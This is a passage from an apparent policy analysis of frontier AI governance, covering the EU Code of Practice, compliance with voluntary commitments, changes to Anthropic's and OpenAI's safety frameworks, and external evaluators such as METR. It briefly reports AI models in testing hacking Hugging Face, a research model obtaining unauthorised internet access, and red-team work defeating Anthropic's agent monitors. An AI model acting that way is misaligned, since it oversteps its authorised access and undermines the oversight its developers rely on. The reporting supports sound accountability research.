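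Commitment 8 was a relatively easy place to start because other industries have plenty of experience with boards and auditors. Similar guidance on how much help with a biological weapon is too much would be harder to write. The research organisation GovAI addresses part of that problem in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. It found that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Companies use different methods, points of comparison and formats, so officials have trouble comparing their results. GovAI made nine recommendations for more complete and comparable assessments.

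Comparable results would help even if the AI Office never set a limit. If four companies tested novices on the same exercise and set their limits between 50 and 60 per cent, a fifth that chose 85 per cent would face pressure to justify it. At present, it could defend the higher limit by saying that its exercise was easier.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argued that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions that partly come from the companies. She proposed a lighter approach, a public taxonomy of the choices behind companies' safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Companies would have to disclose these choices but could still make them as they liked.

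She also wrote that nobody compels companies to disclose these choices as decisions. That is not entirely true of signatories of the EU Code, which must keep records of their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. But the office has to know what to ask for, and the public sees very little of this material. A common list of choices would help with both problems.

### Whether anyone could prove a breach

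The drafters presented the chapter as open to revision. *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), reproduces a statement in which Zacherl and the other chairs and vice-chairs described "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance as circumstances changed and the Commission to review the text regularly.

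The case for open wording is strongest where precise rules would quickly go out of date, because a duty to use state-of-the-art tests becomes more demanding as tests improve. Under the recitals, every commitment is also to be interpreted in light of its purpose, so a company should not be able to use a gap in the wording to avoid a commitment if that would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk.

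Critics can answer that a standard this flexible may be impossible to violate, because a company that chooses the test, the limit and the safety margin can almost always write a report in which its model passes.

But many breaches would be easy to prove. The AI Office can tell whether a company has sent it a Model Report, defined measurable tiers for all four specified risks, included the five samples and explained its changes. It can also check whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework requires stronger safeguards at 60 per cent and the company released a model at 65 per cent without them, the company's documents would be enough to prove the breach.

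The difficult cases are those in which a company follows a framework that is too permissive. Suppose it sets its limit at 85 per cent and releases a model that scores 80, with a well-written justification. The AI Office would first have to ask why the company chose 85. If the company cites no evidence, the office can reject the justification without proving exactly where the limit should be. The office can also run its own evaluations, as Martino Lena notes. If these showed that novices could easily complete the dangerous parts of the exercise, the company would struggle to argue that 85 was "suitable and necessary" for controlling the risk.

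A company with good evidence for a questionable limit would be harder to challenge. The AI Office and the company might each have competent experts, and a court might hesitate to find that the company had infringed the Act merely because officials would have been more cautious. This limits the EU Code's power, though a more detailed text would not necessarily solve the problem. The drafters could have written 60 per cent into the chapter, but they would have needed evidence that it was the right figure.

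The AI Office may therefore be able to prove a breach, contrary to the charge that nobody could, but everyone else would find it harder. A journalist or a rival company can read the published summary of a Model Report, if there is one, but the summary may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards if published. It would rarely contain enough to show that a safety margin was too small or that a three-point rise was not minor.

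## Whether companies have kept their commitments

Researchers who check whether AI companies have kept their promises mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. They can see whether a company has published a report or missed the deadline for one, but they can rarely see what happened inside the company.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed check covers the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined a year after the first group. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the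 rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven scoring zero. Those figures count Palantir, a data-analysis company, as a zero, but the study's detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default because it did not appear to develop frontier models. Using that score raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten zeros.

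For example, one of the three indicators on model weights covered the companies' promise to limit access to people "whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to have published evidence that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned it. Anthropic did not, because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to weights.

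A company with excellent security would have scored zero on all three indicators if it had published nothing about it, so the zero does not mean that any Anthropic employee could copy a model. Anthropic's online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to give staff only temporary access to model weights, with a colleague's approval. The plan was non-binding and described future safeguards, although Anthropic wrote that many of its planned security measures were already in place.

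The scoring could also make a company look better than it was. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points for commitments on marking AI-generated audio and images, although its models produced neither. Without that category, its score would have been 77 per cent.

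Public reporting is the only commitment where failing to disclose means failing to comply, because the companies had promised to publish. The average score for it was 64 per cent. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for publishing safety evaluations of severe risks, such as models giving help with weapons.

Some of the other eleven companies may still have kept their commitments. The first group of signatories made promises only about models more powerful than any then available, which may not have covered Phi-4, the fairly small model on which the researchers assessed Microsoft. The companies that signed in September 2023 have less of an excuse, because their version covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best.

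Companies sometimes rated their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta counted publishing information about its models towards its promise to share information with governments and other companies, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments to the actions it had taken. Readers can use a page like that to find gaps, even if the company thinks there are none.

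### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the original sixteen signatories committed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

Nine of the companies met the deadline. Anthropic, Google, Naver and OpenAI had frameworks well before the summit, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs as it approached. xAI produced a draft in time and promised a revised version within three months, but its finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

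The remaining six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. None was among the twelve companies with published frameworks that METR counted in December 2025, and Z.ai still had not published one by June 2026. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so it must give the AI Office a framework even if it never publishes one.

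Meeting the deadline did not require a good framework, as the low scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues show.

Late safety reports have also caused disputes. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public. It published a short safety report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them.

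Both sides had reasonable arguments. People were already using the model, so a report published weeks later could not help them decide whether to trust it. But neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text sets a date for such a report or specifies whether an experimental version counts as a release. Neither text names anyone to settle the dispute, so it ended without a ruling.

### The AI Safety Index

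The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of safety work. The July 2026 edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June, before that summer's incidents.

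| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F | F | D− |

These grades measure how safe the reviewers think a company's practices are, not whether it has kept its promises. A company could keep every promise and still fail if it had promised very little. All nine did badly on "existential safety", meaning their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The highest grade was D+, and six got an F.

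The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* reports a multimillion-dollar campaign that it launched in early 2026. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which also advocates regulation. Their advocacy doesn't make the grades wrong, but the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's fall from C+ to C reflects worse conduct or a stricter reviewer.

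The index's findings about written promises are easier to verify. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

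### Companies' accounts of the EU Code

A company that signs the EU Code has to explain itself to the AI Office, but most of that exchange is confidential, so the public mainly sees the company's own account.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the EU Code and with California's law. Its older Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk tiers, remained the foundation. At the end of July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI again outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code (Daws, 2026).

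The May document is useful because it commits OpenAI to a scope that others can examine. Its risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The models that hacked Hugging Face that summer were still in testing, so it is hard to tell from this wording whether the processes covered them, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask.

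Outside assessments have mostly compared companies' written policies with the text of the codes. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures and found several gaps. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but its framework did not name a body to oversee risk management or mention audits. OpenAI's framework allowed the company's leadership to overrule its own safety advisers, and did not require it to tell anyone outside the company if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk.

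By the following summer, all five companies had updated their frameworks or published fuller ones. The Future of Life Institute found that some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. This supports the suspicion that some signatories fall short of the Code, but it can't prove a breach, because companies may have told the AI Office more than they published.

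### What Anthropic removed from its policy

In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the deadline in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It then changed the policy to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed work.

The change on 24 February 2026, to version 3.0, was much larger. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version removed that language. Williams and Freund traced the other changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI.

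| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above the acceptable level | Implied a pause in development and release | No commitment to pause |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Model able to do an entry-level AI researcher's work | Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had made the risk acceptable | Threshold and requirement removed; a higher threshold remains |
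| Safeguards for future models | Tiers set out two levels ahead | Set out one level ahead |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed without explanation |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | In force | Kept, whatever competitors do |

Anthropic also added some duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. It publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and its progress towards them. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and the cost is similar.

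Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It said its tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but could not show that it was high either, so reaching a threshold had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. It also said the US federal government had become less interested in regulation. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that its future models would need, it said, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the world might be no safer.

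The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The timing of the change makes this worry more concrete. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

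Critics objected more to what Anthropic had let people believe than to its reasoning. The clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones originally applied only in an extreme emergency, and few people seem to have understood the promise as conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had used that image more than a dozen times and had invited him to hold the company to it.

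The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release models whenever its own arguments satisfied it. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, but came to think that an honest account of the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They still worried that rivals would copy the retreat but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

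They reasonably prefer honesty, but in doing so they concede a good deal to critics of voluntary codes. The old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became hard. Anthropic dropped it before that happened, for the reason the prisoner's dilemma would predict. Rewriting the policy also does not obviously cancel the similar pledge Anthropic made in Seoul.

In April, Anthropic tightened some of its oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The trust is part of the company's structure, but its members don't run the business.

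### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI changed its rules under different circumstances. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required adequate safeguards before release for models that reached the "High" tier, and also during development for models that reached the "Critical" tier. No OpenAI model had reached the Critical tier when the company's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

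On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the hack, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical tier for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

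The changes continued through the autumn:

- **1 September:** OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.
- **28 September:** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those in aviation, an aspiration.
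- **18 November:** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described stricter rules in operation. The most advanced training no longer has live internet access, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

OpenAI appears to have kept the central promise of its framework, because it strengthened its safeguards while Astra was still in development. But OpenAI itself decided when Astra had reached the threshold and which safeguards were enough. The August measures also did not prevent another failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

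Outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI still had a team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Whether a company's new rules are enforceable may also depend on where it publishes them. California can fine OpenAI for breaking its published framework, but a safeguard that appears only in a blog post may not count as part of that framework. If it doesn't, OpenAI could drop it without publishing a justification, though a misleading statement about it could still be illegal.

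### Whether signing made a difference

Even full compliance would not show that the codes had worked, because the companies might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they had no comparison group. The six signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41 per cent. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but they are also among the largest and best-funded developers, and safety was already part of several members' business.

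AI codes, unlike Responsible Care, have few non-signatories to compare with signatories, because nearly every leading American developer has signed at least one. However, the AI Safety Index includes two companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Z.ai, which did sign, scored 0.88 out of 4.3 in the Future of Life Institute's summary, and Alibaba scored 0.87. Both are Chinese developers without a published framework, so signing seems to have made little difference to Z.ai. But this is only one pair of companies, and the pledge may have had more effect where journalists and politicians followed it up.

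The dates when companies published their frameworks are better evidence of the pledge's influence. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot have caused it. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs shortly before or at the deadline, so the deadline probably led some companies to write a framework sooner, and perhaps led a few to write one they otherwise wouldn't have. It is much harder to establish whether the frameworks changed how those companies trained or released their models.

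Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories report back six months after making a commitment, saying what they have done and what they changed because of it. A record of each company's practices on the day it signed would make such a report far more informative. If a signatory of the Accord announces an external auditor on 31 December, for example, the public should be able to find out whether that auditor was already working for the company in September.

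## Whether external evaluators can hold companies to account

An external evaluator working with a company can see much more than a researcher with only public documents, but the company usually sets the terms. To act as a check on the company, the evaluator needs enough access to the model, enough time, the right expertise, independence and the freedom to publish its findings. Someone with authority must also act on those findings. The company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if one of these conditions is missing.

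### When the EU Code requires an outside evaluation

Most companies' safety frameworks let the company decide whether to bring in outsiders. OpenAI's framework promises independent evaluations "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's promise them "as appropriate" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The EU Code is stricter. Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to running their own tests. This doesn't apply to a similarly safe or safer model, or to a company that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite "early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days, and despite promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. A company that fails to appoint an evaluator must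 take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The second exemption deals with a real shortage of evaluators, but a company that offers a low fee or unattractive terms can make the shortage worse and may well find nobody. It has to justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office could ask to see the call and the replies. The duty to allow for extra uncertainty is harder to check. In the earlier example, the company must strengthen its safeguards at 60 per cent and its model scores 52. It could widen its safety margin from five points to six because no outsider had tested the model, and still release it.

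The requirement remained in the final text despite industry opposition, but it was narrowed. The third draft, from March 2025, had a separate commitment on outside assessors and required independent assessments of a model's systemic risks, including tests. The final text requires only the tests. Evaluators who run them have no formal say in how the company uses the results to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

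Industry had asked the drafters to encourage outside assessment but not require it, whereas interface, a European think tank, proposed making it the default. The final text is closer to interface's position, because a company has to justify not using outside assessors.

### How much access is enough

The Code requires "adequate" access for evaluators without defining it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make this more concrete by distinguishing three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and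 change the model's internal calculations directly.

Deeper access helps because dangerous answers may be rare. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for one step in making a weapon once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 500 times has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never seeing those instructions, and would need about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5 per cent. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and can often use far fewer attempts to estimate how likely a dangerous answer is. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model does not normally show.

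Charnock and colleagues defined three access levels by combining these depths with the information and time an evaluator receives. They matched each level to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, outline of the company's own results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
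| AL2 | Adds further training, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds the model's internal calculations and full access to safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

They thought AL1 might suit a minor update and AL2 a large jump in capability, and that companies could already provide AL2 safely. Companies have a reason for caution, since a rival could use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design. But an evaluator can work through a controlled connection without holding a copy of the model.

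The Code does not include these levels, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that others might read its wording differently. But the Code often calls for at least the state of the art. If the AI Office accepted their interpretation, a company releasing a much more capable model would struggle to defend giving evaluators only AL1.

Readers of an evaluation also need to know how far its conclusions depend on the company's word. Two evaluators might each report that a company's safeguards work, although one inspected them and the other relied on the company's description. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show the difference. At the lowest level, which they considered the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The second, which they recommended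 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and a broader look at the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to examine whole companies because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, as happened in the Hugging Face hack six months after they published. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal should therefore be examined carefully, although few other people have the experience to write one.

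### Time

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week each for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and they found no sign that any company had ever allowed more than 20 business days. With three weeks or less, evaluators can look for obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed for technical reasons. A good result after a week is therefore fairly weak evidence of safety.

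Companies have little time between models for outside evaluation, however. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A company that held a public call for 20 business days and then gave the evaluator another 20 would need eight weeks, nearly the whole interval between models. It could halve that time by hiring one evaluator in advance for several models, but that evaluator would have more to lose by upsetting the company.

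### Expertise and independence

To qualify under the Code, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and good information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. Few people meet all these conditions, and many of them know one another. Kalkar and colleagues warned that evaluators and company staff often share social networks and ideas about risk, which could make them overlook the same problems.

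The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It doesn't forbid the company to pay the evaluator. An evaluator with a dozen clients can afford to lose one, but an evaluator that earns 80 per cent of its income from a single developer probably depends on that developer financially, so it would be hard to call independent under this definition.

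Developers pay for some external evaluations but not others. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of outside testers and Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture as examples of evaluations that the developer commissions and pays for.

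An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still be too close to it. SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

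The social ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public on an important point. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator with no legal right of access depends on the company's goodwill, no matter who pays its salaries.

### Freedom to publish

The Code gives more explicit protection to evaluators who test a model after its release. Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which lets them see what a criminal could do after getting round those safeguards. Companies must also share the models' written reasoning where it is available. The company chooses the evaluators, but must publish its criteria for assessing applications.

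The company must not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for their tests or what they publish, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

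Thirty business days is six weeks, or about two-thirds of the average time between models. Suppose a company released a model on 1 September 2026 and an evaluator started testing it that day. After 20 business days, on 28 September, the evaluator reported a serious problem. The company could delay publication until 9 November, by which time it would probably have released the next model. Customers would learn of the problem after many of them had moved to a model the evaluator had not tested.

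The delay makes sense when an evaluator finds a way around the safeguards, because the company needs time to fix the problem before criminals read about it. It makes much less sense when an evaluator finds that the company's own tests were poor, but it still applies. The clause covers only publication, so an evaluator could presumably tell the AI Office at once.

Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker protection than those who test it afterwards. The company must include any available reports from them in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It must do so in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. But the 30-day limit applies only to testing after release, so a company could require strict confidentiality from an evaluator who tests the model earlier, and the public might never see the report.

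### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 companies began to let evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement that Charnock and Williams call an embedded assessment in their September paper. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack.

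The OpenAI investigation shows that evaluators can be on site and still lack access. The evaluators in that case could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to analyse that they delegated a substantial part of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic has since gone further and started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have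 less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with four organisations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Having four evaluators makes OpenAI less dependent on the views of one small group. But a problem that falls between their agreed scopes may go unexamined, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a delay.

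### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR's first major report under its closer arrangement with Anthropic shows the arrangement's value and limits. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

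Outsiders have trouble checking that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

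Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a report on how a company speeds up its research would interest competitors. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR was able to publish more from a pilot earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

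METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report was more definite than the private version, which nobody could have learned from public documents. In the public report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

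Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. An evaluator with both versions can catch this sort of problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

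### Who has to act on a finding

METR questioned Anthropic's account and published a judgement on it, which covers much of what Bovens meant by accountability. But METR could not impose consequences. If Anthropic disagrees about the threshold, METR cannot make it add safeguards.

A cooperative company may respond to criticism anyway. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The second version covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. An evaluator has less influence over a company that is rushing to release a model and thinks the criticism is wrong.

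*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a way to make findings harder to ignore. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. A named senior employee would have to respond, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Particularly serious concerns would go to a government agency if nothing else had worked.

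The last step matters most when the board is part of the problem, but the government agency needs the power to act. The AI Office already has some of that power over signatories of the EU Code, whose Model Reports must explain whether and how outside evaluators' input affected the decision to proceed. If an evaluator warned that a safeguard was weak and the company released the model anyway, the AI Office could ask why and, if the answer was poor, consider whether the company had broken the AI Act. The evaluator would then have a role like that of the audit offices Bovens described.

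### Who could audit the Accord's signatories

The Accord's signatories have until the end of December to hire an auditor, but the text does not make clear who is qualified. Anthropic mentioned its Accord pledge when it announced METR's new access, so it may count METR as its evaluator. But METR's November report would not be enough on its own, because it assessed the speed of Anthropic's research, while the Accord calls for assessing whether a company's safety controls work.

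Evaluators are also short of people. If METR did the same amount of work at all six signatories at once, it would need about 15 full-time staff for eleven weeks to cover one subject. The Accord's controls cover at least four, from cybersecurity to chemical threats. If each took as much work, covering four at once would require about 60 people.

Large consulting and accounting firms could supply the staff. Accenture is already working with Anthropic as an evaluator, but big consultancies often want to sell other services to the same clients. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They compare this ban to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has specialist knowledge of biological risks but would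 need help with other risks.

It might be sensible for an accounting firm to check the company's procedures and records, and for specialists to test its models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggested that organisations without enough expertise could form consortia or use subcontractors. But someone would still need to combine the findings for the directors, because a company could pass the check on its records even if its tests were too easy.

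### Accreditation, pooled fees and assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues argued that developers still control the terms of most evaluations, including what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. They thought embedding evaluators inside companies could make this control seem normal. They proposed instead a system of independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. Two of the four authors work for Humane Intelligence, which is in the evaluation business, and all four belong to a foundation that promotes independent evaluation.

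One remedy is accreditation, in which an official or professional body decides who is competent to evaluate AI and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues also wanted an "auditor of auditors" to inspect the evaluators' work. Accreditation would keep out incompetent evaluators but do little about competent ones that want to please their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that depended on risky mortgages.

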